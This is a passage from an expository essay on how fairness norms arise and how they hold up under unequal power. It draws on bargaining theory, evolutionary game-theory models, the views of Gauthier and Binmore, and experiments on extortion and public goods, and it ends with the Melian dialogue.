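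The states that best survive accidents may not be the best ones to live in. *Evolution of Moral Norms* (Harms and Skyrms, 2007) applies Young's test to a Stag Hunt in which a successful stag hunter gets 4, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3. Everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag, but hunting hare is stochastically stable. In bargaining games, the test selects the Nash bargaining solution, which is an equal split when the players are in the same position.

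The result also depends on how people learn. *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario, 2024) takes account of how players retrieve memories and finds that, in the long run, unfair conventions can emerge in fair settings.

### When one player makes an offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share and a responder accepts or rejects it. The responder gains by accepting any offer above zero, so a rational, selfish proposer should offer as little as possible, but human proposers usually offer far more. Evolutionary models can also produce fair offers, but for different reasons.

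Suppose a proposer can offer either 5 or 1 of ten dimes. A proportion r of responders refuse an offer of 1, and the rest accept either offer. Offering 1 then earns the proposer 9(1 − r) dimes on average, compared with 5 for a fair offer, so the low offer earns less whenever r is above 4/9.

Refusing a low offer costs the responder 1 dime, so refusers always do slightly worse than accepters while low offers continue. But if low offers disappear first, the two earn the same, and the share of refusers stops falling. Suppose half the proposers start by making low offers. Under the replicator dynamics, if 80 per cent of responders initially refuse, low offers die out while about three-quarters of responders are still refusers. If only 60 per cent initially refuse, the share of refusers falls below 4/9 before low offers have disappeared, and low offers take over.

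Fair offers persist in this model because proposers learn to avoid offers that get refused before responders learn to accept less. Occasional low offers can still erode fairness, since responders who accept them do slightly better than those who refuse. Refusers then become rarer unless enough other responders experiment with refusal to replace them.

Reputation gives responders a reason to refuse low offers. Suppose proposers offer 5 to anyone they know has refused a low offer, and 1 to everyone else. A responder who refuses 1 now can get 4 more next time. If w is again the chance of another dealing and q is the chance that the next proposer knows about the refusal, refusing is worthwhile when 4wq is greater than 1. With w at 0.6, q must be above about 0.42. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) describes several models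 in which reputation discourages selfish offers. Other researchers it cites have obtained fair offers by placing players on networks, or by having them alternate randomly between the two roles.

Chance alone can also make a generous offer the proposer's best choice. Suppose a proposer doesn't know the smallest share a responder will accept, and these minimums are spread evenly between nothing and the whole cake. An offer of a share s is accepted with probability s and leaves the proposer 1 − s, so the proposer's average share is s(1 − s), which is highest when s is one-half. Responders who accept less still do better, so selection will lower the minimums unless random variation keeps restoring them. Chance matters more in finite populations, and Mandal and colleagues list finite population size and rare mutation among the factors other researchers have found to promote fairness.

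Their own model relies on repeated dealings between the same two players. In each round, one player offers either half the cake or a smaller share, while the other demands one of the same two amounts. If the demand exceeds the offer, both get nothing. In a single round, fairness isn't stable, because when the offer is half, a player who demands the smaller share gets just as much as one who demands half. If players who demand less become common, offering the smaller share becomes the better strategy.

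When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's last move. Mandal and colleagues find that the strategies that sustain fairness depend on the game's expected length. In shorter games, the players can sustain fairness by each copying the other's last offer or demand. In longer games, fairness requires the proposer to copy the responder's last demand and the responder to demand half regardless of the last offer.

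A simple case suggests why. Suppose the low amount is one-tenth of the cake, and the responder demands half in the first round and then copies the proposer's last offer. A proposer who always offers a tenth gets nothing in the first round but nine-tenths in every later one, while a proposer who always offers half gets half in every round. Always offering a tenth therefore gives a larger expected total if the chance of another round is above 5/9, or an average of more than 2.25 rounds. Against a responder who demands half every time, a proposer who always offers a tenth gets nothing.

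## What does bargaining theory count as a fair share?

Most of the models so far put both players in the same position, so an equal split was the natural candidate for a fair one. Real parties often differ in how much they can gain from a deal and in what they would have without one. Bargaining theory describes such a situation by the set of payoff pairs the parties could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from the set.

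Suppose Adam and Eve can reach any pair of payoffs that adds up to at most 100, except that Eve can never get more than 50. If they disagree, both get nothing. Three well-known solutions give these answers:

- The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the pair that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If Adam gets x and Eve gets 100 − x, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest when x is 50. The division is 50/50.
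- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have got. Adam could have got 100 and Eve 50, so Adam gets twice as much as Eve. The division is about 67/33.
- The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. The division is again 50/50.

Only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes because of the cap on Eve's payoff. Without the cap, it too would give 50/50. Nash ruled out such a change by assuming that the choice should stay the same if some options disappear but the chosen one remains. A defender of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can answer that an equal split gives Eve her best outcome but leaves Adam with only half of his.

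The Nash and egalitarian solutions agree here, but only the egalitarian solution depends on the units in which we write down each person's preferences. Those units are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we remove the cap and double all of Adam's numbers, his preferences stay the same. The Nash solution still picks the same deal, now written as 100 for Adam and 50 for Eve. The egalitarian solution now gives each of them about 67, or about 33 for Adam and 67 for Eve in the old units. An egalitarian therefore has to say how one person's gains compare with another's.

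Binmore (1988) argues in *Gauthier and Nash* that ethical decisions require comparing utility between people, and that the Nash solution, which does without such comparisons, has "no merit as an ethical concept". He uses it only to predict what two self-interested people would agree on. Nash supported this prediction with a version of the demand game in which the players are slightly uncertain which claims are compatible. Suppose Adam claims 70 and Eve 30, and each extra unit either claims lowers the chance of a deal by 2 per cent. One more unit would raise Adam's payoff by only 1.4 per cent, so he does better to claim less, but it would raise Eve's by 3.3 per cent, so she does better to claim more. Their claims must be equal for neither to have a reason to change.

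Other procedures lead to other solutions. Hervé Moulin designed a game that yields the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. Adam and Eve each bid a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the lower bidder accepts, a referee runs a lottery that gives them the deal with the probability the higher bidder named, and otherwise leaves them at the disagreement point. If the lower bidder refuses, he or she makes a counter-proposal on the same terms, and a second refusal ends the bargaining. Binmore finds these rules unnatural because nobody has explained who would organise the game or what would make the players obey the referee.

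### What each side can fall back on

Now let Adam and Eve divide 100 without the cap, and let Adam's disagreement payoff rise while Eve's stays at zero.

| Adam gets without a deal | Gain to divide | Adam's share | Eve's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |

If Adam's disagreement payoff is d, the Nash solution maximises (x − d)(100 − x), which gives him (100 + d)/2. The other two solutions give the same divisions because in each row both parties have the same amount to gain. In the last row each gains 10 by agreeing, so an egalitarian who counts only gains has no grounds to object to a 90/10 split.

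None of these solutions depends on where Adam's 80 comes from. He may have saved it, or he may be able to seize it from Eve if she refuses his terms.

### Gauthier's fair bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining among rational, self-interested people. He also argued that such people would keep their bargains even when they could gain by cheating. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's account a partial theory of distributive justice, because it covers only what people gain by working together, beyond what each could have produced alone.

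Gauthier's rule for dividing that gain is minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get and then gives some of it up. A party's relative concession is

(claim − amount received)/(claim − starting payoff).

The parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the example with the cap, Adam claims 100 and Eve claims 50. At 50/50, Adam concedes half of his claim and Eve concedes nothing. At 67/33, each concedes a third, and any other division makes one of them concede more. With two parties, the rule gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky division.

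Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, offers a reason why people might settle on this rule. Undetected cheats reduce what everyone else gets from cooperation, and nobody can predict whom they will hurt most. The person who gains least is the most likely to find leaving worthwhile, so an arrangement is most stable when the smallest gain is as large as possible. This is a good reason to protect whoever gains least, but a weaker reason to measure gains as a fraction of each party's highest claim, since a person deciding whether to leave will compare her share with what she could get outside. Binmore rejects the search for a rule that holds in every context and thinks the answer depends on how the parties negotiate.

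Gauthier's condition on the starting point is known as the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's requirement that anyone who takes land leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso, as quoted in *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* (1988), "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". If Adam's 80 consists of what he could take from Eve by force, it doesn't count, so his starting payoff returns to zero and the fair division changes from 90/10 back to 50/50. If he could earn the 80 by himself, it still counts, and the fair division stays at 90/10.

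Self-interested people might accept the proviso because the alternative rewards aggression. Koons sets out the argument with a two-person game. If bargaining starts from whatever people could seize, someone who alone invests in preying on the other gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both invest, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get 3 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both invest. Under the proviso, investing in preying on the other brings no advantage in the bargain, and both can keep their 3.

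Koons thinks the argument fails. People could instead work out how each would do in a fight with only their natural strengths and weaknesses, ignoring acquired weapons. Nobody would then gain by arming, but the naturally strong would still start ahead. The cost of an arms race is therefore a reason not to reward weapons, but it doesn't show that strength itself should bring no advantage.

Gauthier's division also depends on who bargains as a unit. In an example from Koons, any two of three people can get 1 each without the third, and all three together can choose among these schemes:

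| Scheme | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each person alone starts from 0. Each can claim at most 4, because the other two could get 1 each without that person. Scheme B gives everyone half of their claim, and no other scheme makes the smallest fraction as large. If the first two people commit to acting as a bloc, they start from 1 each, which they can get without the third person, and can claim 5 each, because the third person alone gets nothing. Scheme A gives each of them half of their possible gain and gives the third person three-eighths of theirs. Scheme B would give the first two only a quarter, so the rule now selects A. Koons calls this a tyranny of the majority, which the majority reaches while following the rule for fair division exactly.

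Gauthier expected rational people to refuse unfair terms. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that someone who accepts unfair deals as well as fair ones has more partners, and still benefits when other people's refusals discourage greed. Koons proposes that people also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms. Refusal then becomes stable once enough people practise it, whatever standard of fairness they share. Koons therefore treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem, which a society will tend to settle by precedent.

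According to Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), Gauthier later proposed a different view, that rational agents look for outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Every division that uses up the whole 100 meets that condition, so the condition alone does not settle anyone's share.

### Binmore's route from shared food to fair shares

Binmore agrees that a standard of fairness solves a coordination problem, but he thinks evolution gave all humans the same basic method of solving it. His account starts with the risk of hunger. Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately, and each day one of them, with equal chances, brings home ten pieces of food and the other none. If the first five pieces keep a person alive and the next five are only pleasant, both do better with five every day than with a gamble between ten and nothing. Neither knows who will be lucky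 tomorrow, so both have reason to favour sharing. They can't write an insurance contract, but they can enforce the same arrangement because they deal with each other repeatedly.

Binmore thinks this bargain closely resembles the original position, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents or place in it. Nobody in that position would neglect the worst-off, because anyone might turn out to be one of them. Adam has to imagine being Eve in the original position, whereas in the food bargain he only has to imagine being unlucky himself.

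The ability to weigh other people's gains against one's own may have come from family life. Natural selection favours animals that care about relatives in proportion to their relatedness, so a full cousin's welfare counts for one-eighth as much as one's own. Binmore guesses that people then began, partly by mistake, to treat some strangers as kin. Most such mistakes would have been harmful, but a few happened to produce a stable way of dealing with strangers, and these lasted. He doesn't think people reason this through consciously when they share a dish or let someone through a door.

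Binmore's main evidence is that hunter-gatherers as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari have had no bosses and have shared food, especially meat, very equally. He says they hoard food when they think they can get away with it, and share because the others would punish them if they didn't.

With strangers, relatedness can't supply the weights. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, says that people learn them from their culture, and calls them social indices. If Adam's index is a and Eve's is e, the egalitarian solution requires

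(Adam's gain)/a = (Eve's gain)/e.

Two parties with equal indices and nothing to fall back on divide 100 equally. If their indices, a and e, are 2 and 1, the "egalitarian" division is 67/33. Psychologists have similarly found that people think it fair for gains to be proportional to each person's worth, whether they measure worth by effort, need or status.

A utilitarian solution instead divides each person's payoff by their index and makes the total as large as possible. Binmore thinks the original position leads to a utilitarian result if some outside power enforces the bargain, and to an egalitarian one if nobody does. An example from his book *Natural Justice* makes it easier to see why. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, reproduces it. Adam and Eve must choose one of ten places to meet, and get 4 and 2 respectively if they fail to meet.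 Three of the places give these gains over not meeting:

| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |

With equal indices, place 6 is the egalitarian choice, place 7 is the Nash solution and place 8 is the utilitarian choice. People who don't know whether they will be Adam or Eve expect an average gain of 26 from place 8 and 24 from place 6, so they will choose place 8 if something binds them to the result. If nothing does, whoever turns out to be Eve gets 16 and would rather draw again for an expected 26. At place 6 both get 24, so neither would gain from another draw.

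The economist John Harsanyi developed the original position independently of Rawls and used it to defend utilitarianism. Both assumed that people would honour the bargain, Rawls because of a natural duty and Harsanyi because of moral commitment. Binmore considers both appeals wishful thinking. He argues that early humans had no reliable outside enforcer, so their sense of fairness would have been egalitarian.

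### Fairness as a balance of power

Binmore insists that fairness evolved to balance power and does not replace it. Power affects the result of his egalitarian solution in two ways. The formula counts gains from the status quo, so if Adam already has 80 and Eve has nothing, equal indices divide the remaining 20 equally and leave them with 90 and 10. The indices also reflect the existing power structure. Binmore expects them to change in any settled context until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash solution. In the meeting example, people would come to give Adam and Eve indices in the ratio 3 to 2, and everyone would regard place 7 as fair. Hard bargaining, without any appeal to fairness, would have given Adam and Eve the same result.

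In this theory, fairness still lets people settle small or new questions at once, using weights they have already learned, but it gives Eve little protection in the long run. Binmore thinks, for example, that a campaign against slavery in the ancient world would have achieved nothing, since even Aristotle believed that some people were natural slaves. He wants reformers to find out which arrangements could last before they ask which would be best.

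The economist Robert Sugden, who commented on Binmore's lecture, accepts the naturalistic approach but doubts that people use anything like the original position. His example is two drivers approaching a crossroads, one of whom wants to turn across the other's path. In Sugden's experience, the driver who arrives first goes first. He follows this rule because he expects others to, and he thinks breaking it is unfair because it harms him. Drivers don't have to imagine being each other to follow the rule, which probably spread because it is simple and easy to extend to new situations.

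Binmore replied that he too thinks norms develop gradually, but that Rawls and Harsanyi had discovered something real about fairness. He did not explain why the original position is needed to explain the crossroads, and Sugden's account is simpler and would fit the Illinois half-share as well. Binmore's theory has an advantage over Sugden's only if, as Binmore predicts, people everywhere adjust fair shares in the same way when need, effort, ability or status changes. His remarks on status are hard to reconcile. In the lecture, he predicts that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share than someone of lower status, but in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* he describes an eighteenth-century dinner at which a poor relative would be in trouble for taking too much.

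Ślepowroński grants Binmore's account of how fairness evolved but questions how Binmore uses it. Binmore wants societies to apply the original position to large reforms, yet he repeatedly warns against drawing lessons for whole societies from small, close-knit groups. He also says little about hierarchies and markets, which coordinate far more people than fairness norms do. Ślepowroński argues that if fairness suits bands of foragers who eat what they catch within days, the theory may give us reason to distrust our egalitarian instincts in a modern economy. This argument counts against Binmore's hopes for reform more than against his explanation. But Ślepowroński adds that today's foragers are more varied than Binmore suggests, and that most live in places too harsh for farming, so they may be a poor guide to our ancestors.

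### When people can choose their partners

Binmore lets culture determine how much each person's gain counts. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, show how competition for partners could determine it instead. They simulated 500 individuals, some of whom produced 2 units of a resource in each period of cooperation and others only 1. When two met, the program picked one at random to decide how to split the resource. The other knew in advance what share to expect and could refuse, in which case both went back to looking for partners. Individuals who gathered more over their lives left more offspring, who inherited their offers and demands but not their productivity. At the start, nobody shared anything and everybody accepted any terms.

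When new partners were easy to find, offers rose over the generations until they matched contributions. A less productive individual gave a more productive partner 66 per cent of what they made together, and received 33 per cent when the more productive partner made the offer. Equally productive partners split the product in half. The pattern held when productivity varied continuously and simple neural networks set the offers and demands.

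Each individual's alternatives explain these numbers. Two productive individuals make 4 units together and can expect 2 each. A productive and a less productive individual would make 3, and the productive one will not accept less than 2 of them. The less productive one can get 1 with a partner of its own kind and won't accept less. These disagreement payoffs already add up to 3, so nothing remains to divide, and the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all give the same shares. Offering more than 2 would not help either, because the individual making the offer would end up with less than it could get elsewhere.

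When new partners were hard to find, offers stayed low, and whoever set the division kept most of the product, even if they had produced less than half of it. Proportional shares therefore depend on both sides being able to leave easily, as well as on what each contributes.

Debove and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's reputation and that reputations are always accurate. Their model also leaves out camps and families, which could limit real foragers' choice of partners. They acknowledge that hunter-gatherers often share meat without regard to who caught it, but suggest that good hunters may be rewarded later and in other forms. They cite evidence that generous hunters and hard workers are central to their communities' social networks. They also accept that the model can't show whether a taste for proportional shares is inherited or learned.

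The theory only partly fits the Illinois contracts. It predicts the tenants' larger shares on the poorer southern land, but not the northern half-share, which varies little with soil quality. Competition for partners may bring each person's share closer to what they contribute, but an established custom can evidently persist despite considerable competition. Where competition does determine the shares, people who contribute little receive little, and a partner who could produce nothing would receive nothing.

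## What happens to fairness when one side is stronger?

In most of the models so far, neither party can take the other's share, but suppose that a landowner can take his tenant's. Each round, the two produce a harvest worth S. The landowner can honour an agreement that gives the tenant s and keep S − s, or seize the whole harvest. After a seizure, the tenant never works with him again, and the landowner gets a fallback payoff of f in each later round, which he might earn by farming alone or finding another tenant. His discount factor, d, is the weight he gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

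Honouring the agreement for ever is worth (S − s)/(1 − d) to him. Seizing the harvest is worth S now and df/(1 − d) later. He has no reason to seize it if

(S − s)/(1 − d) ≥ S + df/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

s ≤ d(S − f).

The right-hand side is the upper limit on what the tenant can get from a landowner who cares only about his own payoff. The table shows this limit when S is 100 and d is 0.9, next to the tenant's share under the Nash solution if the tenant has nothing to fall back on.

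| Landowner's fallback | Ceiling on the tenant's share | Tenant's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 40 | 54 | 30 |
| 80 | 18 | 10 |

An equal split of the harvest fails once the landowner's fallback exceeds about 44. If the landowner is strong enough, it fails at any level of patience, because even with d equal to 1 the weaker party can get at most S − f, which is 20 when the fallback is 80.

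The Nash solution gives the tenant (S − f)/2, which is below the ceiling whenever d is above one-half. So however strong a patient landowner is, he will keep an agreement that splits the gain from cooperation equally, but he may break one that splits the whole harvest equally.

Strength can also prevent agreements that would benefit both sides. Suppose the landowner can get 80 without the tenant, and the tenant can get 19 without the landowner. Together they produce 100, which is 1 more than their separate total. The tenant won't accept less than 19, but the landowner won't reliably honour more than 18, so they don't reach an agreement.

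This illustrative calculation assumes that the tenant can't resist. If the tenant could spoil 50 of the harvest during a seizure, the ceiling would rise by only (1 − d) × 50, or 5. If the tenant could instead lower the landowner's fallback by 50, the ceiling would rise by 45, because losing future income matters much more to a patient aggressor than losing part of one harvest.

### Unequal customs between visible groups

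A custom can favour one side even when neither is stronger. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a demand game in which players claim 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Each player has a visible tag, dark or light, that is unrelated to ability or need. Players remember what recent opponents with each tag claimed. They usually make the claim that would have done best against those opponents, but occasionally choose at random.

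Suppose a light player remembers 20 dark opponents, of whom nine claimed 70 and 11 claimed 50. Claiming 50 would have earned 27.5 on average, so the light player does better to claim 30, which always succeeds. Suppose also that a dark player remembers 20 light opponents, of whom 15 claimed 30 and five claimed 50. Claiming 70 would have earned 52.5 on average, so the dark player does better to claim 70 than 50. When light players claim 30, dark players have more reason to claim 70, which in turn gives light players more reason to claim 30.

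In one run with 50 players of each type, a class system had formed after 225 periods. Players shared equally with their own type, but when the two types met, dark players took 70 and light players 30. In another run, dark players again dominated and shared equally among themselves, while light players could not settle on how to divide things among themselves. Other starting points led to equal shares within and between the groups.

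The 70/30 custom counts as a fairness norm, though the group that gets 30 has little reason to call it fair. It wastes nothing, unlike the mix of greedy and modest players in the cake game without tags. As Skyrms points out, tags create perfect correlation between the strategies that meet. Between groups, greedy players meet only modest ones, and within each group, people who claim half meet only each other.

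Equal division still has the advantage in the very long run, but Axtell and colleagues found that escapes from the class system were too rare to study systematically, even with only ten players of each type.

Some customs become impossible when one side has a better fallback. Suppose a member of each of two groups can claim 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a cake. If their claims add up to more than the whole cake, the member of the weaker group gets nothing and the member of the stronger group gets a fallback.

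| Stronger group's fallback | Stronger gets 1/3, weaker 2/3 | Both get 1/2 | Stronger gets 2/3, weaker 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| 0.4 | Not stable | Stable | Stable |
| 0.55 | Not stable | Not stable | Stable |

With a fallback of 0.4, a member of the stronger group would rather have no deal than accept 1/3 of the cake. With a fallback of 0.55, even half the cake is worse than no deal, so the only custom left is the one that gives the stronger group 2/3.

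Smaller advantages matter too, although they leave all three customs stable. Consider a player whose opponents claim either 1/2 or 2/3. With no fallback, the player does better by claiming 1/3 than 1/2 once more than a third of opponents claim 2/3. With a fallback of 0.2, this happens only once more than five-ninths of them do. The stronger group is therefore slower to learn to claim 1/3, which gives the weaker group more time to learn to do so instead. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, applied such models to academic collaborations and found that the partner with more to lose from a failed project can end up with worse terms.

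One powerful member can give a whole group an advantage in bargaining. LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, simulated two groups of five players who could claim 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. They gave just one player a better fallback if bargaining failed. The better this fallback was, the more often that player's whole group came to claim 6 from the other group, and the less often it came to claim 4. Players who had learned to make modest claims against the powerful player made the same claims against the rest of that player's group.

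The advantage persisted when players kept separate memories of each person they had met, because they still relied on their experience of the group when they met someone new. In another version, both groups included stronger and weaker players, and some players with the better fallback still got the smaller share. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this to housework. Women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of it, which is hard to explain if each couple bargains only from its own circumstances. A custom that reflects the average position of men and women could explain it, though the model doesn't show that the custom arose this way.

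Small numbers can also put a group at a disadvantage. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner) calls this the cultural Red King effect and shows that it can arise without prejudice, even when the groups differ only in size. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, minority members meet the majority in nine out of ten encounters, while majority members meet the minority in only one out of ten. The minority therefore learns much faster how to deal with the other group. If all claims are equally common at first, claiming the largest share earns the least, so minority members soon stop claiming it. By the time the majority has learned much about the minority, making large claims against minority members has become more profitable.

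The effect can reverse when bargaining involves coercion. In the models in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022), majorities have the advantage when conflict is severe and minorities have it when conflict is mild.

### Extortion

A player in a repeated game can also get a larger share by choosing when to reciprocate. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that they called extortionate. An extortioner returns a partner's cooperation only some of the time, so that the partner gains by cooperating but the extortioner gains more.

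The table gives an example with Axelrod's payoffs, which are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one player defects. The extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates in the next with the probability shown.

| Who cooperated in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from the last round | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
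|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the partner | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation in the last round as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the change is 22/26 − 1 = −4/26. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column is 26 times the change in every row, so it must also average zero. The extortioner's average gain over mutual defection is therefore three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

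If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds and averages about 3.73 a round, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects, both soon get 1 a round. A partner who cares only about their own payoff should therefore always cooperate. Tit for Tat is similar but keeps the two players' gains equal.

Extortion doesn't require greater strength, since both players have the same moves and payoffs. But an equally strong partner can resist by refusing to cooperate. The partner then loses 0.91 a round and the extortioner loses 2.73, so a stubborn partner may force better terms. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports that people in earlier experiments often resisted this way, and that extortion almost never evolved in models where the players were equals. Hilbe and colleagues asked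 what would happen if one player could replace the other.

### Experiments with unequal power

Hilbe and colleagues ran their experiment with 167 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. In each group, a "double player" played a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two "single players" for 60 rounds. The games used Axelrod's payoffs, and each point was worth 10 cents.

In 17 groups, the partners stayed the same throughout. Another 29 groups had a third single player, who waited and earned nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the active single players with the one waiting. Without replacement, a single player could always secure 10 cents a round by defecting. The threat of replacement lowered this guaranteed (minimax) payoff to zero, so the folk theorem allows equilibria in which single players always cooperate and the double player hardly ever does.

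| Groups | Double player's average payoff per game (cents) | Single players' average payoff per game (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Without replacement | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| With replacement | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| With replacement, double player an extortioner | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| With replacement, double player not an extortioner | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Hilbe and colleagues counted a double player as an extortioner if they cooperated clearly less than their partners and still made it worthwhile for partners to cooperate. Thirteen of the 29 double players who could replace a partner met this test, compared with one of the 17 who could not. Single players who cooperated in half the rounds or fewer had a 51 per cent chance of being replaced, while those who cooperated more had a 17 per cent chance. A few single players tried to resist an extortioner, and they were usually soon replaced.

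Extortion mainly moved money from one side to the other. The payoffs of a double player and a single player added up to 43.2 cents per game in groups with an extortioner and 44.2 cents in the other groups. This comparison is weaker evidence than the effect of the replacement rule, because the researchers sorted the double players by how they behaved, and some of those players may have behaved differently because they happened to have more compliant partners.

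The result is also evidence that power does not always decide the outcome. Sixteen of the 29 double players did not use their advantage to extort, although they were anonymous and had only money to gain. The folk theorem allows both fair and exploitative equilibria in this game, and the groups reached both kinds.

In *Bosses and Kings* (2011), James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker studied a more direct form of power, using a game that other researchers have since given to AI agents. They compared two versions with matched payoffs, one in which players built up a common fund and one in which they took from an existing fund. To make power unequal, they had three players in each group of four move first and the fourth move after seeing their choices. A fourth player who was a "boss" had the same options as the others, while a "king" could also take what they had put into, or left in, the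 fund. Groups did about equally well in both versions when all players had equal power, but when power was unequal, they missed more of the possible gains in the taking version. The ceiling formula, which depends only on payoffs, can't explain this difference. People seem to react differently to someone who takes from them than to someone who fails to give.

A person can have more resources than a partner without being able to replace or rob them. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, varied people's resources and productivity in an experiment with more than 1,600 participants. In the two-player games, each player received tokens every round and chose how many to contribute to a common project. In some treatments one player received 36 tokens and the other 12.

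In one game, two players contributed tokens to a project that multiplied the contributions and divided the result equally. Suppose the richer player starts with 36 tokens and the poorer with 12, and both are equally productive, so that each token contributed becomes 1.6. If both contribute everything, each gets 48 × 1.6/2 = 38.4, so the richer player gains only 2.4 while the poorer player gains 26.4. Both players contributed everything in about 26 per cent of rounds. Richer players usually contributed more tokens than poorer ones but a smaller fraction of what they had, and payoffs were less unequal than endowments. Groups produced the most when the richer player was also the more productive one.

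In the other game, both players received a fixed reward of 20 if their contributions reached a threshold. With equal productivity, they needed 24 tokens between them. They could give 12 each, which was all the poorer player had, or each give half of their tokens (18 and 6). Both are equilibria, and each treats the players equally in some respect. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with unequal endowments missed the threshold more often, especially in the early rounds, and they attribute this partly to disagreements about what was fair. The most common outcome was still for both players to give half of what they had.

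The richer players in these games couldn't seize anything or exclude anyone. Their behaviour suggests that richer people can accept a norm of proportional contributions when they have little to gain from it, but it doesn't show whether they would keep to that norm if they could take the poorer player's tokens.

### Coalitions of the weak

The strongest person in a group is rarely stronger than everyone else combined. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foraging bands lack bosses because their members act together against anyone who tries to become one. They begin by mocking or ignoring him. If he persists, they may shun him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates anyone who would otherwise dominate it. Hunting weapons help, since they let even a weak person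 kill a strong one.

Under the ceiling formula, a coalition can protect someone too weak to protect himself by reducing what a strong man would have left after robbing him. Suppose the strong man's fallback of 80 comes from dealings with eight other families, each worth 10 to him. If he robs one partner and nobody else reacts, he keeps the full 80, so he will honour a share of at most 18. If four of the families would refuse to deal with him afterwards, his fallback falls to 40 and the ceiling rises to 54, which is enough for an equal split. If all eight would refuse, the ceiling rises to 90.

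Each family presumably benefits from dealing with the strong man and would prefer to leave the boycott to the others, so it needs a reason to join. It may join if it expects to be robbed next, or if the others would shun a family that kept dealing with him. The same motives support reputation and punishment among equals, so the coalition depends on reciprocity among the weak.

Hilbe and colleagues' experiment shows how easily such a coalition could fail. A successful boycott would have needed all three students, who could not talk to one another. Even if the two active players had refused an extortioner's terms together, the waiting player would have had good reason to accept them, since that player earned nothing until someone lost a place.

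A coalition can also oppress. In Koons's example, three people choose among schemes of cooperation, and two of them gain at the third's expense by bargaining as a bloc. A band that can restrain a bully can use the same methods against an unpopular member who has done nothing wrong.

Refusing to cooperate works only against someone who needs other people. If the strong man could produce his 80 alone, a boycott by all eight families would leave the ceiling at 18 unless they could take or destroy what he produced.

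## How does conditional fairness differ from impartiality?

In 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to attack Melos, a small island colony of Sparta that had tried to stay neutral in the war between the two cities. Melos was too weak to defend itself and had little to offer that Athens couldn't take. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenian envoys told the island's leaders to leave justice out of the discussion. They said that justice matters only where neither side can overpower the other, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

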